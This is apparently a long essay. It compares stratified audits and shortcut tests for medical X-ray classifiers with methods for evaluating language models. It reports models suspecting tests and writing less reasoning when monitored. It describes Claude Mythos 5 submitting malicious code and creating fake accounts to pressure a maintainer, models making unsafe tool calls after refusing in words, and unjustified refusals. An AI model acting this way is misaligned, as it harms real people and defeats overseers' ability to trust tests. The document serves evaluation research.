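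The 96% shows that testers cannot assume the model takes their scenarios at face value. It doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because a model that wonders about tests all the time would also wonder about them in ordinary use. Nor does it show that the suspicion changes what the model does. Both conditions have to hold before a test misleads anyone, and a little algebra makes this clear. Suppose a model's conduct depends only on whether it believes it is being tested:

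- t₁ is how often it believes this during tests, and t₂ how often it believes it in real use.
- b₁ is how often it misbehaves when it believes it, and b₂ how often when it does not.

The rate of misbehaviour is t₁b₁ + (1 − t₁)b₂ in tests and t₂b₁ + (1 − t₂)b₂ in real use. Subtracting one from the other gives

rate in real use − rate in tests = (t₁ − t₂)(b₂ − b₁)

If either bracket is zero, the tests give the right answer no matter how often the model suspects them. AISI's figure is relevant only to t₁, and only loosely, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it.

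*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) provides a little evidence about the second bracket. The blogger peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and tested one change to the prompt in one environment. Peralice had picked that change from an earlier post as the most telling one, and calls the new findings very tentative.

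As an illustration, if the model believed it was being tested in 96% of tests, the formula with those two rates would give misbehaviour in about 8% of test runs. If the model had the same belief in only 10% of its real work, the rate there would be about 31%. If it had that belief in 96% of its real work, the rate there would also be about 8%, and the tests would be accurate. Nobody can tell which case applies without also measuring how often in real use the model believes it is being tested.

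Measuring these suspicions is difficult because a model need not write them down. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew that a monitor was watching. A count of suspicions in the written text is therefore best treated as a minimum.

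Anthropic has examined its models' internal activity for suspicions of being tested that the models don't write down. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema reports the results for automated audits. In 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, the internal evidence linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% doesn't conflict with the 96%, because the audits were not AISI's tests and used a stricter standard than whether the model considered the possibility. But cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

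A model's belief that it is being tested may make it behave better or worse. In the experiment with Fable 5.2, the mention of a benchmark made the model behave better. In an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, a belief in being tested seems to have contributed to worse behaviour by Claude Mythos 5. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

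Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people in a test, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief may therefore have been more of an excuse for attacking than a cause. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

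Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Anthropic's four incidents show that a model can be in contact with real systems even when everything it has been given describes a simulation. A model that attacks whenever it thinks nobody real is involved is therefore dangerous. Testers should be more cautious in interpreting good conduct, because a model with a proxy goal and one with the intended goal may both behave well when they suspect a test.

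That caution makes progress hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. A better score on the same kind of test can't settle the disagreement, since either cause would raise the score.

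Developers can try to shrink either bracket in the formula. To shrink the first, they can build tests from production conversations, which give the model fewer clues for telling a test from real use. Anthropic aims to shrink the second by asking Claude, in its published principles, to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But to check that the model has learned this principle, a developer needs to know how it behaves when it does not suspect a test.

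### Outside data and outside examiners

Developers of radiology classifiers sometimes run the tests on another hospital's films themselves. Outside data and an outside examiner are separate safeguards, and a developer can have either without the other. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require external validation of clinical AI models and relies on the developer's own assessment, so a product may reach hospitals with neither safeguard.

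Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined that argument without outside data. The three reviewers were from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and worked solely from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

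Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An independent reader can find weak steps in an argument, as METR did, but cannot discover a proxy goal that the developer's tests missed, because the reader's only evidence comes from those tests. One claim Anthropic made was that its alignment assessment showed severe hidden misalignment to be unlikely. The same report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If that awareness distorted the results, any outside review that relies on them is distorted too. The argument from limited capabilities is less exposed to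 this problem, although a model might also hide what it can do. That argument will also fail once models become capable enough.

An examiner with more access gets better evidence, but the public may not get to see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders cannot weigh for themselves.

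The tools used to test an AI model may also depend on the model itself, whereas an X-ray classifier has no part in choosing the hospital where engineers test it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS, notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug and support the systems that evaluated those models, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own tests.

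AISI's pre-release tests combine an outside examiner with scenarios that the developer did not write. This is closer to external validation in radiology, and it removes the developer's influence over which results count. The model can still suspect that it is being tested, however. Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an evaluation in 96% of runs in one of AISI's own tests.

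## Stratified audits: looking for the cases an average hides

A test at another hospital, like an internal test, usually gives one score for all the patients, and a classifier can score well while failing on a small group of them. A stratified audit measures performance separately for each subgroup, or stratum. It often needs no new images, only more detailed labels on the existing ones. It addresses hidden stratification, in which a class such as "fracture" contains unlabelled subgroups and the model does much worse on some than on others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subgroups.

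### Labelling, reading errors and clustering

In schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups that matter before looking at the model's results, then labels the test images accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied this to the hip-fracture network from Adelaide, the one whose AUC of 0.99 had survived matched controls. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and by how far the broken bone had moved. The last row overlaps with the others:

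| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 0.983 |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 1.000 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |

A faint crack is hard for anyone to see, so the low figures do not point to a shortcut. But subtle fractures are also the ones doctors most need help finding. The method covers only the subgroups its author thought of, and a new treatment can put that list out of date.

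In error auditing, a radiologist looks through the model's missed cases and false alarms for something they have in common, which is how the missing drains were noticed. Nobody has to suspect the subgroup beforehand, but the auditor has to be able to see the pattern. A rare subgroup may produce only one or two errors, too few to reveal one.

The third method uses an algorithm for part of the search. Just before its final answer, a network produces a list of numbers that summarises the image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted these lists for all test images in a class into two, three, four or five clusters of similar lists. For each number of clusters, they picked the two clusters with the biggest difference in error rate, ignoring clusters of 100 images or fewer. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

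Among the pneumothorax films, 84% of the low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% of the high-error cluster. A person comparing the two clusters would probably notice the difference. The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", even though the network had an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for worn joints. Hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and worn joints in 12% and 8%. Clustering can separate a subgroup only if the network's summary of the images already sets it apart.

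### How a small group disappears

The hip fractures show how little a weak subgroup moves an average. Subtle fractures were 38 of the 643, or 5.9%, so

overall sensitivity = 0.059 × sensitivity on subtle fractures + 0.941 × sensitivity on the rest

The reported figures give an overall value of 0.059 × 0.900 + 0.941 × 0.986 = 0.981. This would have risen by only half a percentage point if the network had found subtle fractures as reliably as the others, and would still have been 0.928 if it had missed every subtle fracture.

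Even the sensitivity for subtle fractures is imprecise. A value of 0.900 on 38 fractures means about four misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.96. Small subgroups have little effect on an average, so it can easily hide their errors, and an audit has too few cases to measure those errors precisely.

### A gap between men and women

Hospitals usually record age and sex, so audits often use them as strata. Studies had found that networks detected some chest diseases better in one sex than the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the gap for collapsed lungs to the chest drain.

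They used slice discovery, a family of automated searches for subgroups ("slices") on which a model does badly. Their version has four steps:

1. Take the network's internal summary of each image.
2. Condense it to 128 numbers with a small extra layer, trained to keep what matters for the diagnosis.
3. Cluster the sick and the healthy patients separately.
4. Rank the clusters by Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one.

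In the Brier score, a sick patient whose predicted probability of disease is 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, and one whose predicted probability is 0.2 adds 0.64. Unlike AUC, the Brier score can be computed for a cluster that contains only sick patients.

The slices suggested that drains mattered, and the network was more confident of a collapsed lung whenever a drain was present, in both sexes and in both sick and healthy patients. In the labelled films from Stanford, about half of the men and half of the women with a collapsed lung had a drain. Among those without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. A classifier that detects only drains would score 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women by the formula used for the three hospitals.

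Olesen and colleagues then balanced the Stanford test set so that the same proportion of men and women had drains. The gap between the sexes was statistically significant before balancing (p < 0.001) but not after (p > 0.1). This does not prove the gap was gone, and the slices also differed in which other diseases the patients had. But an auditor who looked only at sex would have found a real gap and could easily have blamed anatomy or a shortage of women in the training data.

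The same search turned up a shortcut that the researchers had not known about, ECG cables on the chest. For atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, they labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst slices of patients with and without the condition. Among patients without it, cables appeared in 95% of the worst slice and 10% of the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of the worst slice and 99% of the best. The search had reduced the labelling to 400 images, which non-experts could do.

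Labels for strata can also be wrong. The drain labels in this study came partly from non-experts. They mark drains on fewer than half of the NIH pneumothorax films, which is the third conflicting figure for that dataset.

### Subgroups that nobody recorded

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, searched for subgroups that, unlike images with a visible ECG cable, can't be identified by eye or from hospital records. They argue that clustering a network's internal summaries of images can miss such groups, because training teaches the network to discard technical variation between images even when that variation causes errors. So they clustered the images directly. Their method uses a Fourier transform to break each image into wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. It then averages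 the strength of the patterns at each level of detail to give each image a profile, and groups images whose profiles have similar shapes.

For fluid around the lungs in the NIH films, dividing patients by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam gave AUCs between 0.82 and 0.86, but the worst spectral cluster had an AUC of 0.645.

This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the lowest of several small clusters will look bad partly by chance. Halimi and colleagues did check that their clusters differed more in AUC than random groups of the same size and mix of diagnoses, but they tested the spread across clusters in a pooled test set, not this particular cluster. Some images had profiles that fitted no cluster. Across three diseases and three outside collections, the network did worse on these images than on the whole test set in seven of nine comparisons and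 better in the other two. An unusual profile is therefore a reason for caution about a new image, but it does not explain what went wrong, and visible or demographic differences did not readily explain it either.

Sometimes the failing subgroup is an entire diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested models that answer written questions about an image. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on NIH films, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each finding, sex and age band:

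| Model | Accuracy on all findings | Pneumothoraces found, of 432 |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 38% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 67% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 0% |

The two models that found none were barely above chance overall, so their averages gave little reassurance. MedGemma is a better example of a misleading average. It had the highest accuracy, but it found far fewer collapsed lungs than Lingshu, and while it detected 95% of atelectasis cases, it also wrongly reported atelectasis in 68% of the images without it.

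HuatuoGPT and Qwen again found 0 of 432 pneumothorax cases in a second collection, including the 144 largest. Radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung in that collection, so bad labels don't explain the failure. The models' explanations described healthy, fully expanded lungs in fluent medical language, with no sign of the error. Kale and Bajwa also found no disparity by sex or age, so an audit that used only those strata would have missed a model that never detects a life-threatening condition.

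### From patients to tasks

In an audit of a language model, the cases are conversations and tasks, which can be stratified by kind of task, user, stakes and setting. A developer who reports one rate of misconduct for a whole test suite risks hiding poor results in some strata, just as a hospital does when it reports one sensitivity for all fractures.

The most important division so far is between tests where the model chats and tests where it acts as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave safety training on chat-like prompts to models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and had then begun to misbehave more widely. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that after this training, the misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

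Suppose a test suite has 900 chat prompts and 100 agentic tasks, and a model misbehaves in 30% of both. Safety training lowers the rate to zero on the chat prompts but only to 21% on the agentic tasks, so 70% of the agentic misbehavior remains. The overall average falls from 30% to 2.1%. A developer who saw only that average would conclude that training had removed 93% of the misbehavior.

Dubiński and colleagues reproduced this kind of split under controlled conditions. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it give harmful or extreme answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of good chat. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples. They then asked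 the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. They ran this set once with the plain questions and once with an added instruction to write the answer inside a code template.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, plain | Misaligned answers, code template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code in the mix | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code in the mix | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
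| GPT-4o, insecure code and then good chat | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The last row is much weaker evidence than the results for the mixed data, because 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400, so the later training had removed nearly all the bad behaviour from both strata. The cue can be a topic rather than a format. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

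In these experiments the researchers deliberately put the bad behaviour into the training data. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar split in five openly available models as released. They wrote matched versions of 384 harmful requests, one for plain chat and one for a setting where the model could use tools, for example to change a student's grade or start a bank transfer. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe.

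| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those refused, led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The last column counts only requests that the model had refused in chat, so a failure to recognise harm probably doesn't explain the gap. However, the tool versions also named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that six frontier models sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call in the same exchange, though mostly in scenarios designed to break their safeguards.

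Dividing the results once may not be enough. Command R used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Its 10% looks like the safest result only because it rarely acted, so training it later to use tools more readily could remove that protection.

Training a model on written refusals can also make its tool calls safer, but not reliably. In a small pilot for *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), this training alone reduced harmful tool calls in three cases while preserving at least 94.9% of legitimate ones, but it made another model, Llama-3.2-3B, refuse many legitimate calls too. Safety training on agentic tasks looks more dependable. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes four models that scored poorly on safety as agents even though their developers had already given them safety training. Further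 safety training on agentic tasks improved their scores greatly, and 84% of the gain survived later training for helpfulness. When an audit finds a stratum where a model behaves badly, training on that stratum can therefore be a remedy.

### How training on one stratum can harm another

It would be reassuring if training on some strata at least did no damage to the rest. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model for which this is false. A conditional policy is a rule that behaves differently in different settings. They trained a small language model to imitate two such policies, called Alice and Bob, on multiple-choice questions that carried a label, A or B. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B. Bob does the reverse. The trained model behaves like a mixture of the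 two:

P(answer | question) = w · P_Alice(answer | question) + (1 − w) · P_Bob(answer | question)

At first w was about one half. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on questions labelled A. Alice earns more reward on those questions, so training raised w towards 1. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training changed which policy the model expressed but did not remove its ability to answer.

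In another version, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions fixed accuracy for 2025, and then training on 2026 questions fixed it for 2026, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who kept retraining on the latest tasks would see steady improvement in every stratum tested so far, but the model would still fail on next year's tasks.

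Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these models to fail. Their experiments show that such a failure can happen, but not that ordinary training produces it. Still, they show that a model's score can rise on the audited strata while falling on the others.

### Too many strata

Although a radiologist can write a reasonable list of the kinds of hip fracture, nobody can list everything people ask of a language model, and no auditor may think to include the cues that matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked questions in the same format as the training data, some of the resulting models gave Hitler as their identity even under an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

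The developer has one advantage over an outside auditor, which is access to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues think someone without it is unlikely to guess the cues. A developer can look for what the examples in each training dataset have in common and use those features as strata. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) suggests that this search should include harmless-looking data. Training small models on well-behaved examples about a subject such as privacy made them behave worse on that subject, but broad alignment tests showed no considerable change.

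Even a complete list would take many runs to test. Ten kinds of task, five kinds of user, three levels of stakes and four settings make 600 combinations. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs in one combination, a tester needs about 300 runs of it for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Testing all 600 this way takes about 180,000 runs, and each run of an agent may last hours. With a significance threshold of 5%, about 30 of the combinations would also look unusually bad by chance alone.

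A designed experiment can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Propensity Inference* (2026) introduced 11 environments that gave a model a chance to do something unsanctioned, such as suppressing a message. The study varied features of each environment, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with the request, and estimated how much each feature changed the rate of misconduct. Each run gives information about several features at once, so testers don't have to test every combination. This works well if the features act more or less independently.

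A stratified audit works badly if misbehavior requires several conditions together. This may be true of a proxy goal that affects behavior only when the model has a motive, an opportunity and the means. For example, a model might misbehave in 40% of runs where all three conditions hold and never otherwise, with each condition holding independently in a tenth of the tests.

| Runs the tester looks at | Rate of misconduct |
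|---|---|
| All | 0.04% |
| One condition holds | 0.4% |
| Two conditions hold | 4% |
| All three conditions hold | 40% |

An audit that checked one condition at a time would find a rate ten times the average but still tiny. Some evidence suggests that real models behave like this. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations in plain chatbot settings, and attributes agents' failures to situations that combined ambiguity, pressure to be useful and the authority to act. Standard tests may not help auditors choose which combinations to check. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become misaligned during reinforcement learning. Only sycophancy scores did, and only where the way to cheat resembled sycophancy.

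### Letting a program search

One reply to all this is that people need not list the strata, because another model can search for them. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built such a tool, called SURF. The tester supplies a description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request. The program begins with a long list of attributes that a prompt can have, such as being in Russian or demanding a one-word answer. It draws up to five at random, has a language model write a prompt that fits them, sends the prompt to the model under test, and has a judge score the reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. It keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a a new weight:

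weight of attribute a = sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have a

Attributes with more weight appear more often in the next round, so the search narrows to those that trigger the failure. A typical search runs for 5 to 15 rounds of 360 prompts each. The researchers ran about 15 searches in parallel, for a total of 27,000 to 81,000 prompts for each kind of failure.

SURF found failures in every model tested. In the search for unjustified refusals, all 75 final prompts triggered them in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% did in Claude Opus 4.5. Because SURF deliberately searches for failures, these rates don't estimate how often users encounter them. In most experiments, rewording the prompts reduced the failure rate only slightly, so the failures did not usually depend on exact wording. Few people would have thought to test for some of the cues. For example, Sonnet 4.5 refused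 an ordinary programming request, apparently because it contained words like "invoice" and "voucher".

The tester still has to specify which failure to look for, and developers can overlook one they already know about, as OpenAI did when it released a sycophantic GPT-4o. But specifying a failure is easier than specifying its trigger, because a developer can look for deception or sabotage without knowing what might provoke it.

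The search still has difficulty finding conditions that matter only in combination, because it works by building on partial successes. Suppose the list has 1,000 attributes and each prompt gets five. The first round of 15 searches contains 5,400 prompts, so any single attribute will appear in about 27 of them, but a particular set of three will appear together in only about one prompt in 17 million. If two of the three produce no failure, the program has no partial success to build on. Real attributes overlap in meaning, which improves the odds, but probably not enough to rely on.

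Murray and colleagues searched for ordinary behaviors that appear where they don't belong, such as refusing, contradicting the user or writing unneeded code. A model has no reason to hide these. Their program also writes single prompts, whereas in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the misconduct that survived safety training appeared when models acted as agents. To search agentic tasks in the same way, the program would have to generate files, tools and a plausible situation for each of its tens of thousands of trials.

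## Controlled changes: removing the signal or adding the shortcut

An audit compares groups of cases that usually differ in several ways. Patients with a chest drain, for example, have also had treatment, so their lungs look different. A tester can avoid some of this ambiguity by changing one thing about an input and checking how the output changes. The tester can remove the legitimate signal, such as the lungs, after which a sound pneumonia classifier should do no better than chance, or keep the lungs and add a suspected shortcut, which should not change the classifier's answer.

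### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In a negative control, the legitimate signal is absent, so any success must come from something else. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), of Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, created one by training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient drank beer or ate refried beans, which a knee X-ray cannot show. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUC as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

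The jointly trained network of Zech and colleagues scored an AUC of about 0.73 for pneumonia on NIH patients. A score of that size therefore does not by itself show that a network has found anything medical.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes these predictions to differences in X-ray equipment and in the markers that each clinical site puts on its films. If people near one clinic drink more beer, for instance, anything that identifies the clinic helps to predict beer drinking. The researchers tried to remove such differences, with little success. As Hill describes it, a network prevented from learning one cue would learn another that it had not used before. The team found that a network could even learn to predict the year in which a film was taken.

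The result is a warning about a dataset and a method. It does not show that a network trained on the same films to detect arthritis would rely on the equipment, and Health Imaging quotes the researchers saying so. But anyone who announces a surprising discovery from these films should first explain why it is more credible than the beer result.

### Covering the lungs

Another negative control keeps the medical question but hides the part of the image that could answer it. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, placed a black square over the centre of each chest X-ray, covering most of the lungs. They shrank the films until the shorter side measured 360 pixels. The largest black square was 300 pixels wide, enough to cover 69% of a square film. They then trained a network to tell which of four public collections a film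 came from. One of the four contained all the COVID-19 films.

Even with the largest square, the network separated the COVID-19 collection from each of the others with an AUC of at least 0.92. It recognised 88 of the 144 COVID-19 films and wrongly assigned about 3% of the other films to that collection. Most classifiers published at the time used COVID-19 images from this one collection, so a network could have scored well on the same data without using the lungs.

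Maguolo and Nanni did not test the published classifiers, which might still have used the lungs. They recommend reporting a source detector's score alongside that of any COVID-19 classifier trained on such data. This is good advice, but the difference between the two scores would not show how much the lungs contributed, because the same film may be recognisable both by its source and by the lungs.

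They also used the black square to check a proposed remedy, testing on a collection left out of training. They trained the network on COVID-19 films and two of the other three collections, then tested it on new COVID-19 films and the remaining collection. With the lungs mostly hidden, a fair test should give an AUC near 0.5. When all the films uploaded by one doctor were kept together in either training or testing, the AUCs were 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36. The 0.36 came from a collection of children's X-rays, which looked so unlike the other negative films that the network tended to give them higher COVID-19 scores than the real COVID-19 films. Leaving out a collection weakened the shortcut but did not make the test fair.

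A mask cut to the shape of the lungs still shows that shape, which could reveal an enlarged heart. *Mask of Truth* uses masks of increasing size, some hiding the lungs and others hiding everything else, and varies the masking separately in the training and test images. This matters because a network trained on whole films may fail on masked ones only because its training data included none. Hiding the lungs also hides any shortcut that lies over them, so a classifier that relied on chest drains could do no better than chance on the masked films and appear to have been using the lungs.

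### Medical questions answered without the image

Some models accept an image and a written question together, so a tester can simply leave the image out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six collections that developers use to measure how well models interpret medical images. They averaged the results over 13 open models and settings:

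| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Removing the image lowered the score by less than nine percentage points, to 54%. Much of that 54% may reflect legitimate medical reasoning, because a good description of a patient's symptoms can be enough for a diagnosis. But a score on these questions is weak evidence of a model's ability to read images.

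The answer options alone should not reveal which one is correct, so testing a program on them is a stricter control. In three of the collections, random guessing would be right between 17% and 25% of the time. On one of these, MedThinkVQA, random guessing would score 20%, but a program trained to predict the answer from the options and data such as the question's source collection scored 57.8%.

These results show that a cue exists somewhere but not what it is. Wang and colleagues therefore grade the evidence for each suspected shortcut on a ladder:

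1. **Screened:** a rule or another model flags a possible cue, such as a correct option that is much longer than the others.
2. **Supported by ablation:** models can still answer the question when part of the input, such as the image, is missing.
3. **Supported by repair:** models' answers change after an edit that removes the cue but keeps the medical content and the correct answer.
4. **Validated by experts:** specialists agree that the edited question is medically sound and that the shortcut is weaker.

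The audit screened 1,347 cases in which a medical device or treatment material might give away the answer. It confirmed only nine and found 48 more borderline. A device such as a chest tube may be the subject of the question rather than a shortcut to the answer. Some models' outputs also mentioned arrows or circles drawn on an image, but the models lost little accuracy when the researchers erased these marks. Mention of a cue is therefore weak evidence that a model's answer depends on it.

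For the third step, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite options in 306 questions where the correct one was conspicuously long or specific, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points when they removed words such as "always" and "never" that made wrong options implausible, and by 4.8 points when they removed distinctive phrases about place or direction.

A rewritten question may also lower accuracy because it is harder. To check this, Wang and colleagues looked at which wrong answers the models chose. In the questions testing the effect of length, models picked the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. If the questions had only become harder in general, the errors would probably have spread more evenly. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriting could still have made those options more plausible for reasons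 other than length. Their medical reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled rewrites valid.

The team then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Without the image, accuracy on these was 5.2%, far below the 20% that guessing achieves on MedThinkVQA, one of the sources. The low figure is probably due in part to the selection favouring questions that models got wrong without the image, so it isn't a reliable measure of how well the repairs worked. Accuracy with everything included was 26.6%, so little of the apparent skill remained.

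### Adding the suspected shortcut

The spurious score measures the effect of the opposite change, adding a suspected shortcut. Among inputs that the model had placed in another class, it is the share that the model moves to the class linked with the shortcut once the shortcut is added.

The skin-marking experiment described earlier gives a worked example. The melanoma classifier flagged 17 of 107 harmless moles before the researchers drew on the skin, which leaves 90 that could flip. With ink, it flagged 58. If the original 17 were all still flagged, the ink flipped 41 moles:

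spurious score = (58 − 17) / 90 = 46%

If none of the 17 was still flagged, the ink flipped 58 of the 90, or 64%. The true score is in that range, and finding it requires each mole's before-and-after results, not only the totals.

A tester also needs to know how often an unrelated alteration would flip the answer. Suppose a mark of the same size, but with no link to melanoma in the training data, flipped the answer for 5% of the moles. Then about 41 of the 46 percentage points would be due to something specific about the ink. The spurious score also leaves out changes that do not cross the threshold, such as a shortcut raising a patient's predicted probability of disease from 0.05 to 0.45 when the threshold is 0.5, so the average change in probability is worth reporting too.

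The added feature can be subtler than a mark. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts that included a background blur.

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, assigned a symbol to each of five conditions and stamped the symbols on training chest X-rays as watermarks. They gave 81% of the films the symbols of the conditions the patient had, 9% the symbols of the conditions the patient did not have, and 10% no symbols. Each symbol was therefore nine times as common on films with its condition as on films without it.

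They tested the networks on 234 films labelled by three radiologists. They used each film as it was, then with the symbol on every positive film, and then with the symbol on every negative film. These are the average AUCs for the five conditions:

| Network | No symbols | Symbol on positive films | Symbol on negative films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained without symbols | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
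| Standard, trained with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same, after more training without symbols | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Trained on images and reports with symbols, then on films without them | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The network trained without symbols serves as a control. Its scores barely changed, so the symbols hid nothing important on the films. The network trained with symbols did just as well on the unmarked films, so a tester who only removed the suspected shortcut would have found nothing wrong. But when the symbols were on the negative films, this network ranked almost every healthy patient above almost every sick one.

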